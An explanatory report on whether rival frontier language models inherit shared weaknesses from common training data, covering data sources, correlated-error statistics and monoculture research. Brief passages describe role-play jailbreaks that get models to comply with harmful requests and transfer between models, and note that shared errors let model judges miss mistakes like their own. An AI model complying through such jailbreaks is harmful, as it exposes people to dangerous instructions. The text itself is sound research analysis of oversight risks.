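# How frontier models come to inherit common weaknesses

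## How a frontier model is built and where its parts come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from 2026, are examples. The companies that build these models compete for the same customers, but they draw on much of the same public text, the same basic design and some of the same published methods. A weakness in that shared material could turn up in several models at once, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. Shared weaknesses matter because people often treat the models as independent, thinking that one might catch another's mistakes.

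### Pretraining

Building a frontier model starts with trillions of words of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. The model is a transformer, a public neural-network design that almost every developer uses. How it processes text depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights.

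Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Models trained this way also learn many other skills. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, point out that GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, yet could do simple arithmetic and write bits of computer code once a user showed it a few examples.

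The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. If a thousand web pages give the wrong year for a battle and ten give the right one, a model that predicts the wrong year will usually receive a smaller penalty. This is the simplest way a model can inherit a weakness from its sources.

The developer does much of this stage itself. It writes the filters that remove poor or illegal pages, removes duplicates, and decides how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data recipe" for the sources and these choices together. The developer also carries out the training run, which is one complete pretraining of a model. A run starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so a second run on the same recipe ends with different weights.

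Developers get most of their training text from other people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, lists Common Crawl (a free public repository of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler fetched, material from partners, and private datasets from third parties. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, pages from Anthropic's crawler, licensed and private datasets, and physical texts that the company acquired.

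The two companies use separate crawlers, but both crawl the same web. Both say that their crawled pages include technical material and document-sharing sites, but neither names the sites or breaks the text down by source. Both put their total in the top band of the EU form, which covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. The summaries therefore show that the companies used some of the same kinds of source, but not how many of the same pages ended up in both models.

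Developers who publish everything let outsiders see more of how a model is built. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divides base model training into pretraining, "midtraining" on a more selective data mixture, and an extension stage that prepares the model for long documents.

### Post-training

After pretraining, a model continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because that is what follows a question on many web pages. Post-training uses three main kinds of material to shape how the model answers, reasons, acts and refuses.

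Written examples pair a prompt with a good answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict that answer token by token, much as in pretraining. Preference judgements pair a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In automatically graded tasks, the model attempts a problem without an example answer to copy. If it is a maths problem, for example, a program checks the final number, and training reinforces the attempts that passed.

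Open models show how much of this a developer can get ready-made. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the public datasets used in each post-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute: one set of written examples, one of preference pairs, and two of graded tasks in maths and instruction following. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeated Olmo 3's post-training, except for the graded tasks, using 2.1 million written examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the written examples came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and another 50,000 from OpenMathInstruct 2, a public set of maths problems. Anyone building a rival model can download the same files, including the mistakes in them.

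Each developer chooses the order of the training stages. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B was trained on written examples, then preferences, then graded tasks. Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, was trained on graded tasks before preferences, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to graded tasks.

Other developers appear to borrow in the same way. *Motif 3* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe separate models, but both cite pretraining datasets that the chipmaker NVIDIA has put online, and both cite the same paper on a modification to the transformer. *Motif 3* also cites NVIDIA's post-training data and its open library of practice tasks with the programs that grade them. These citations show that both teams looked to the same supplier, but they are weak evidence of borrowing because they don't show how much of the material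 went into either model.

The frontier companies are vaguer about where their data comes from. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, and conversations from users who allow their use. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data, including examples of real office work produced by experienced professionals. It does not name the vendors, so an outsider cannot tell whether they also work for Anthropic.

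Both companies also use synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. OpenAI made some of it with its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with specialised models, including models from third parties. Anthropic says only that its synthetic data came from speech, language and vision models, including some unreleased Anthropic models. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass habits between companies' models even if their training data has no web pages in common. Developers also test their models on many of the same public benchmarks, and engineers who change employers take their know-how with them.

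### Common weaknesses, inherited or not

A common weakness is an input or situation on which several models fail in the same way. The models may share a false fact, as when three models from three companies all date a battle to 1642 when it was fought in 1643. They may share a reasoning error. When a problem says that a farmer picked 40 apples, five of them small, and asks how many apples he picked, several models subtract the five and answer 35. They may also share a failure to refuse, as when models that would turn down a plain request for dangerous instructions comply once it is wrapped in elaborate role-play. Such a wrapping is called a jailbreak, and a jailbreak template that works on several models exposes a common weakness. One standard test set that Chang and colleagues used combines 300 harmful requests with 91 of these templates.

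Models can come to share a weakness through inheritance, where each gets it from a common source, or through convergence, where each acquires it separately because it faced the same hard problem or found the same easy shortcut. The wrong year looks like inheritance, since there are many possible wrong years and three models would be unlikely to all give 1642 unless they learned it from the same pages or copies of them. The apples mistake is harder to classify. The models may have trained on the same school problems, where nearly every number matters. But problem-writers everywhere tend to leave out useless numbers, so a model trained only on problems its own company wrote might well make the same mistake.

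Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues note that all the models they tested tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply when requests used the strongest jailbreak templates, so any two models would agree to some degree regardless of their ancestry.

Even in the textbook example of an inherited error, it is hard to tell whether the shared source caused it. For years, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and many of the resulting models used green grass in the background as a sign that the animal in front was a cow. Bommasani and colleagues present this as an error that a shared dataset made standard across models. The dataset may be the cause, but because cows do stand on grass, a second team that gathered its own photographs would probably have produced a model with the same error. Settling such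 a case requires changing the source, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the weakness goes away. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can run that test on them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for inherited weaknesses rests on four premises:

1. Developers draw on the same sources.
2. Those sources carry weaknesses.
3. Training passes the weaknesses on to the models.
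4. As a result, the models fail on the same inputs more often than independent models would.

If all four hold, a group of rival models gives less protection than its number suggests.

The first premise is less secure than the second. The company summaries support it for web text, but Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that private data often outweighs public data in companies' own models. The second premise is hard to deny, since the web is full of errors.

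The main dispute is whether models trained on common data also fail in common ways. A filter may remove the bad pages, later training may correct what the model learned from them, and chance also plays a part. When Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training, the success rates of individual jailbreaks correlated at 0.984 between models from the same training run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data recipe, and 0.779 between models from different recipes. Sharing a recipe therefore added little to the correlation, and rival companies never share a training run. These models had at most a billion weights, so the result may not carry over to frontier models, but it is a reason not to assume that common data leads to common failures.

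Assessing the fourth premise requires a baseline, the amount of agreement to expect if the models shared nothing relevant. The premise could be true even if the third is false, because convergence also makes models fail together.

The fourth premise, whatever the reason for it, matters most to people who rely on the models. Suppose a hospital has one model draft 1,000 summaries and a second model check them, and each model fails on 10 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, both models fail on about 10 summaries. If the errors fall on exactly the same cases, both fail on 100, and the checker catches none of the first model's errors. Attackers benefit from the same overlap, because a jailbreak developed on one company's model may work on another's without further work, which researchers call transfer.

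How to fix a weakness depends on its cause. Cleaning up a shared dataset helps with a weakness that models inherited from it, but does little about one that each model would have picked up anyway.

### From software monoculture to foundation models

Concern about shared weaknesses is older than language models. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same viruses at the same time. Windows then had some 94 per cent of the American market for consumer client software. They wrote that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next machine they reached was very likely to be the same kind as the last. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach them all. To limit such attacks, Geer and colleagues recommended using a mix of systems,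 much as farmers grow more than one crop to protect against blight.

Their publisher, a trade association, had already campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust courts, and not everyone accepted the diagnosis. Geer (2003) returned to the subject in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* after heated discussions over whether software monocultures exist and what they would mean.

Geer had feared a sudden attack, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that uniformity can do harm even without one. They define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked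 candidate still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, at some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by choosing the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own judgement. The proof rests on two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second. A firm that hires second therefore does better with a new, independent ranking than by taking the runner-up from the shared algorithm's list after its rival has hired the top candidate. The second condition is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the other firm. The size of the loss in practice is open to argument. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market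 and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

Bommasani and colleagues extended the worry to large AI models in the same year. They used the term "foundation model" for a model that trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks, and they compared its role in security to that of an operating system. One flaw in a foundation model can reach every application built on it, but a single well-defended model could also protect all those applications.

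Rival frontier models differ from two Windows machines, which ran the same code, and from two adaptations of one foundation model, which start from the same weights. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model. But rivals can share the material they are built from. Bommasani and colleagues expected models that train on similar data to acquire similar errors, but called for more research on how far this goes.

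Some of that research came a year later, when Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person*. The hypothesis is that systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. It is the published idea closest to the four-premise argument. To test it, they measured how often every system failed the same person and divided that by the rate expected by chance. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing a foundation model did not always raise it, which surprised them, and much depended on how they adapted the model. Failures coincided more when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the model's own weights.

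## Testing whether models fail together more than chance predicts

Engineers faced this question with ordinary software long before language models. A safety-critical system can use N-version programming, which means running several programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification and acting on the majority answer. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs.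 But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, compared with about 130 expected if versions with those individual failure rates had failed independently.

In a companion study, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote among three versions still failed almost twenty times less often, on average, than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990.

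### How difficulty produces joint failures

Programs written by separate teams can fail together more often than their average failure rates would suggest, even if the teams don't copy from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They gave each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a newly written program fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² across inputs, which is higher than the square of the average failure rate unless every input is equally difficult.

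Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

P(both fail) = average of θA(x) × θB(x) = (average θA) × (average θB) + Cov(θA, θB)

The product of the two averages is the joint failure rate we would predict from the individual failure rates alone. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It can also be negative, for example when A's programs fail only on inputs that B's programs always get right, so the two never fail together.

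The formula also works for language models if questions replace inputs and companies' ways of building models replace development methods. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. No model fails the 500 easy ones, and each model has a 40 per cent chance of failing each of the 500 hard ones, independently of the other models. Every model is then 80 per cent accurate. Someone who knew only the accuracies would multiply 20 per cent by 20 per cent and expect two models to fail together on 40 questions. The two models will fail together on about 80, because all their failures are on the hard questions, where the chance of a joint failure is 16 per cent. The covariance accounts for the extra 40, which come from differences in difficulty between questions rather than from anything the models share.

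If both models then learn the same falsehood and fail 50 of the hard questions every time because of it, joint failures rise to 122 (those 50 plus 16 per cent of the other 450). Each model's accuracy falls to 77 per cent.

To find out how much of the 122 comes from difficulty, an analyst has to estimate how hard each question is, usually by counting how many models fail it. If all 100 of the analyst's models learned the falsehood, the 50 questions look impossible. The expected number of joint failures is then 122, so there seems to be no excess. An excess appears if the analyst can add 100 models that never learned the falsehood.

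| Models used to estimate difficulty | Estimated failure rate on the 50 questions | Expected joint failures | Excess in the observed 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 23% | 53 | 69 |
| 100 that learned the falsehood | 100% | 122 | 0 |
| Those 100 and 100 that did not | 70% | 96.5 | 25.5 |
| Only the 100 that did not | 40% | 80 | 42 |

Only the last row recovers the true effect of the falsehood. It requires models known to be free of the shared source, and nobody has such frontier models when that source is web text.

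### When two wrong answers match

A shared falsehood should push models towards the same wrong answer, so matching wrong answers are better evidence of a common source than a count of joint failures, which leaves out what each model answered. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong answers match, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

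| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong options per question | 3 | 2 to 9, usually 9 |
| Agreement if wrong models pick at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agree more than the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, both failed about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Such close agreement would be very surprising if the companies had built their models separately, so there may be a link that neither has announced.

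The random rates in the table assume that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the wrong options. This is rarely true of exam questions, because their writers include wrong options that look right. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75 per cent of the wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5 per cent each. Two models with nothing in common would then agree on 59 per cent of their joint errors. In the worked example, the shared falsehood gives nearly the same figure without any tempting options. The models agree on the 50 questions and on a third of the other 72 joint failures, or 61 per cent of the total. HELM's 60 per cent fits either explanation. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the figure, because models that all give the right answer then count as sharing a wrong one.

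Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where they had no consistent information about architecture, coming from the same company added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation above average.

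Much of the 7.6-point architecture result probably comes from inherited weights rather than design, and rival frontier models do not have inherited weights in common. Hugging Face's leaderboard mixes models that large developers trained from scratch with versions that individuals downloaded and trained further. Two people's adaptations of Meta's Llama, for example, share both an architecture and the weights they started from. Kim and colleagues kept up to five adaptations per person and say their selection lets them study the effect of a shared base model.

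The regression predicts that two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, will still choose the same wrong answer on about 40 per cent of the questions they both miss. That is three times the random rate. Company and architecture therefore explain only a small part of the excess, and the rest could come from training on the same web text, from tempting wrong options, or both. The regression's very small margins of error are misleading because it treats 60,726 pairs as separate observations, when they come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

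Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings, and the differences correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. But errors in the human ratings would produce some correlation even between unrelated models, because if the human rater is too harsh on an applicant, both models will seem too generous.

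They then simulated hiring. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. Part of that gap is reasonable, since some résumés suit a job badly and any competent screener would reject them.

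### CAPA and the rise with capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined joint failures and matching errors in one number, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each question, the probabilities that the two models give to each option are multiplied together, and the products are added up. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. Using probabilities instead of top answers avoids treating nearly identical models as opposites. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ although the models behave almost the same.

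Chance agreement depends on p₁ and p₂, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The expected rate is the chance that both models are right plus the chance that both choose the same wrong option, assuming that models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the two rates are equal, and 1 is the maximum.

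CAPA's estimate of chance agreement doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose the questions in the worked example have four options each and every model puts all its probability on one answer. The two models that share nothing then have a CAPA of 0.15, because the same questions are hard for both. The shared falsehood raises it to 0.32. So a positive CAPA doesn't show that two models have a common source, although a difference between two CAPA values can still be informative.

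Goel and colleagues were most worried by their finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that one company's reuse of its own models would not distort the result. The trend appeared on both benchmarks they used. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, and other researchers have reported that models' internal representations also converge. If this trend continues, models will get worse at catching each other's errors as they become more accurate.

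Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. But difficulty could produce such a trend in another way. Suppose better training turns 300 of the 500 hard questions into easy ones and leaves 200 that models fail half the time. Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent and CAPA rises from 0.15 to 0.29, yet the models still share nothing. Progress on moderately hard questions that left the hardest ones in place would therefore look like growing similarity. Goel and colleagues also found that the trend was stronger in models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. This is consistent with models inheriting weaknesses through shared post-training data but doesn't establish that they do.

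Shared mistakes matter in practice when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

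### Putting difficulty into the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the same two leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a researcher revising his own earlier reading. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

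Each model has an ability. Each question has a value d, which is higher for easier questions, and a value a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated the abilities and question values from the models' answers, then subtracted the predicted probability of success from each actual result. If the differences for two models are positively correlated across questions, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

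Jo and colleagues found strong correlations between models, as the earlier studies had, when they treated every question as equally difficult. Most of the correlations shrank substantially when they let difficulty vary, and some became slightly negative.

The baseline adjusts for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. It treats each answer option as a separate item, which turns HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items, so a wrong option that fools most models gets its own difficulty. But this adjustment would also remove the shared errors that arise when most models have learned a falsehood from the same web pages.

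Jo and colleagues recognised this risk and tested it by changing which models they included. When they fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models fell to the level of noise, even though models from one company probably have a lot in common. As they added models from other companies, the correlations among OpenAI's models grew. They saw the same pattern in a simpler, controlled setting, where they trained 40 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, to predict people's incomes. The forests looked independent when analysed on their own, but looked alike once the analysis included other types of model.

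Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A baseline could, for example, list exactly which models will pass and fail each question, which would leave no correlation over, whatever had caused the failures. Statistics on the answers alone therefore can't establish how much the models share. The analyst has to decide beforehand what the baseline may explain, and Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines to see whether the conclusion holds.

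When Jo and colleagues followed their own advice, they got a different answer for each leaderboard. On HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well. The models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be too similar for the method to detect what they share, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that matched their makers and families rather than strengths in different subjects, so Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some real shared structure. But many Hugging Face models are adaptations of the same few base models, so this is better evidence for inheritance through weights than for inheritance between rival companies.

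Whether to adjust for a question's difficulty depends on why it is hard. If it needs a long calculation, the baseline should account for its difficulty, because any model would struggle with it. If it is hard because thousands of web pages give the wrong date, the difficulty is itself the inherited weakness, and adjusting for it removes the effect the analyst is looking for. With or without the adjustment, the two models in the worked example both fail on the same 122 questions, which is what matters to someone who uses one model to check the other.

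The data are also getting old. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring test included a Claude Sonnet from October 2024 and Llama 3.3. Applying the link between accuracy and similarity to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 means assuming it still holds after almost two years of rapid change.

### Changing what the models share

Experiments that vary what the models share avoid much of the argument about baselines. Bommasani and colleagues tested the component-sharing hypothesis this way. On its own, their ratio of observed to expected joint failures has the same weakness as the other measures. The two unrelated models in the worked example have a ratio of 80 to 40, or 2, because of difficulty alone.

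Bommasani and colleagues trained two or three models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, all the models trained on the same sample of people. In the other, each trained on a separate sample of the same size from the same dataset. The ratio of observed joint failures to those expected by chance was higher when the models shared a sample, even though error rates and the difficulty of the test cases were nearly identical in the two conditions. This is direct evidence that shared data can cause joint failures.

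The effect was uneven. In some tests on US census data, separate samples led to as many joint failures as shared samples, or more. The results of the two conditions also became more similar as the samples grew, because any two large samples from one population are much alike. Likewise, two frontier developers with no web pages in common could still have data similar enough to produce similar errors.

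To test the effect of sharing a foundation model, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a public foundation model for images, and others from random weights. Failures were most concentrated among the models that started from random weights, although those models shared less. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, a broad shared source can reduce joint failures by replacing a narrower one.

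They also adapted RoBERTa, a public text model, in several ways. Models adapted with a method that kept 99.92 per cent of the weights unchanged failed together about as often as models adapted with one that could change every weight. How much two models have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates two causes of joint failure that these experiments mix. In its setting, several models train on one dataset. If the dataset happens to contain nobody from a small group of qualified job applicants, every model may reject those applicants, and retraining on the same data won't help. Other failures come from randomness in training, such as the starting weights, and retraining with fresh randomness gives another chance of getting the right answer. Cohen and colleagues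 prove that, for training methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every run fails on such a case shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Rival developers already train their models separately, which protects them against this second kind of failure but less against gaps that appear in everyone's data.

### Answers with no right or wrong

Many requests people make to chatbots have no single correct answer, so researchers have to measure how similar the answers are instead of counting errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then used an OpenAI model to turn every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They compared the embeddings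 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matching embeddings and close to 0 for those of unrelated texts.

Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two main groups in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possible reasons, but say the causes remain unclear because companies don't disclose how they train their models.

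For scale, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they are about the same thing. In one version of the original paper, Jiang and colleagues accept this and describe the figure as a reference for scale rather than a matched baseline.

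Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison using answers from 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the ideas. The pairs' typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same request.

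In a test of how often single models repeat themselves, Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Only 20 to 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs reached that level. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. Because the 61 per cent comes from single models, it is little evidence of whether rival models agree. The average similarities between different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost exactly the level of the different-idea pairs. These numbers are stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that rival models sound the same.

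From the labels, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the original models' time metaphors mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. They then collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and rivers appeared in 81 per cent. The two-group description was wrong only in understating how much one idea dominated. Time was an unusually favorable example of this repetition, though, because its metaphors were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Asking for something less obvious also reduced the repetition. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

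None of this shows that the models share a weakness. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may be reproducing human habits accurately. Finding out whether models give less varied answers than people would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

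## Overlapping web text in pretraining

Common Crawl is the only dataset that both OpenAI and Anthropic name in their EU summaries. The nonprofit behind it crawls the web at intervals and publishes the pages as dated snapshots, which go back to 2008 and which anyone can download. If rival models learn the same errors from the web, many of those errors probably reach them through this archive.

### From a crawl to a training set

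The raw archive is full of menus, adverts, spam and repeated pages, so developers filter it before training. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes the four steps behind seven of the largest public datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. Software extracts the readable text from each page. Simple rules then remove pages that are very short or in the wrong language. Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical pages. Finally, developers score the remaining pages with a small model trained to tell high-quality text from average text, and keep the pages that score well.

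The resulting datasets differ partly because developers start from different web snapshots. According to *Dated Data* (2024), C4 comes from a single April 2019 snapshot, while RefinedWeb draws on snapshots from 2008 to February 2023.

Developers also borrow each other's filters. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building training sets, tested four public datasets, found that RefinedWeb produced the best models, and adopted its filtering rules. A borrowed rule removes the same kinds of text from each dataset that uses it. C4's rules, for example, discard pages that contain obscene words, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. That text would be missing from the training data of every model trained only on C4.

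Most developers add other sources to the web crawl. One mixture in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) took 79 per cent of its text from Common Crawl and C4. The rest was code from GitHub (5.2 per cent), scientific preprints (4.6), books (4.2), Wikipedia (3.8) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (3.3).

These smaller sources can have more influence than their size suggests. The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, so a mistake in one article appears in the training data three times, or more if other websites have copied it. The Pile, RedPajama and the Stack also all take code from GitHub, so a flawed function that programmers have copied between projects could end up in all three.

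### How much the public datasets overlap

Estimates of overlap range from almost nothing to most of a dataset because researchers count different things as a match. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for identical documents and found that C4's documents made up 0.04 per cent of mC4-en, whose makers started from all of C4's crawl data and more. mC4-en is about ten times larger than C4, so the figure would be about 10 per cent if every C4 document had a match. The paper suggests that formatting differences explain the shortfall, since a stray line break is enough to make two copies of a page count as different.

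Comparing web addresses gives much higher figures. *FinGPT* (2023), a report on Finnish language models, compared two Finnish datasets built from different Common Crawl snapshots with different filters. The larger dataset contained 65 per cent of the smaller one's addresses, and the smaller contained 29 per cent of the larger one's. In a comparison of the text from 100,000 shared addresses, between 73 and 84 per cent of the five-word sequences in one version also appeared in the other, depending on the direction of the comparison. A false date on one of these pages would usually appear in both datasets, even though an exact comparison would find no match.

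*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured overlap between pretraining datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The largest overlap was 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text that two teams had independently kept from Common Crawl. Some pairs shared much less. CulturaX shared 9.16 billion Arabic tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24.

Different filters produce distinguishable datasets even from the same archive. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* reports that one can tell fairly reliably which of the seven datasets a passage came from. So two corpora can differ systematically and still contain many of the same pages.

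The highest overlap figures come from languages with less text online than English. Developers probably keep more of what they find in those languages, which would make their datasets more alike. Nobody has published a comparable figure for two frontier models, because the companies don't release their training data.

### What the frontier companies disclose

The EU AI Act requires "sufficiently detailed" summaries of training content. But Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers have to say on the official form whether they used each kind of source, but not how much, and that nobody audits their answers. The developers of all 11 models he had collected summaries for, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, reported using public datasets.

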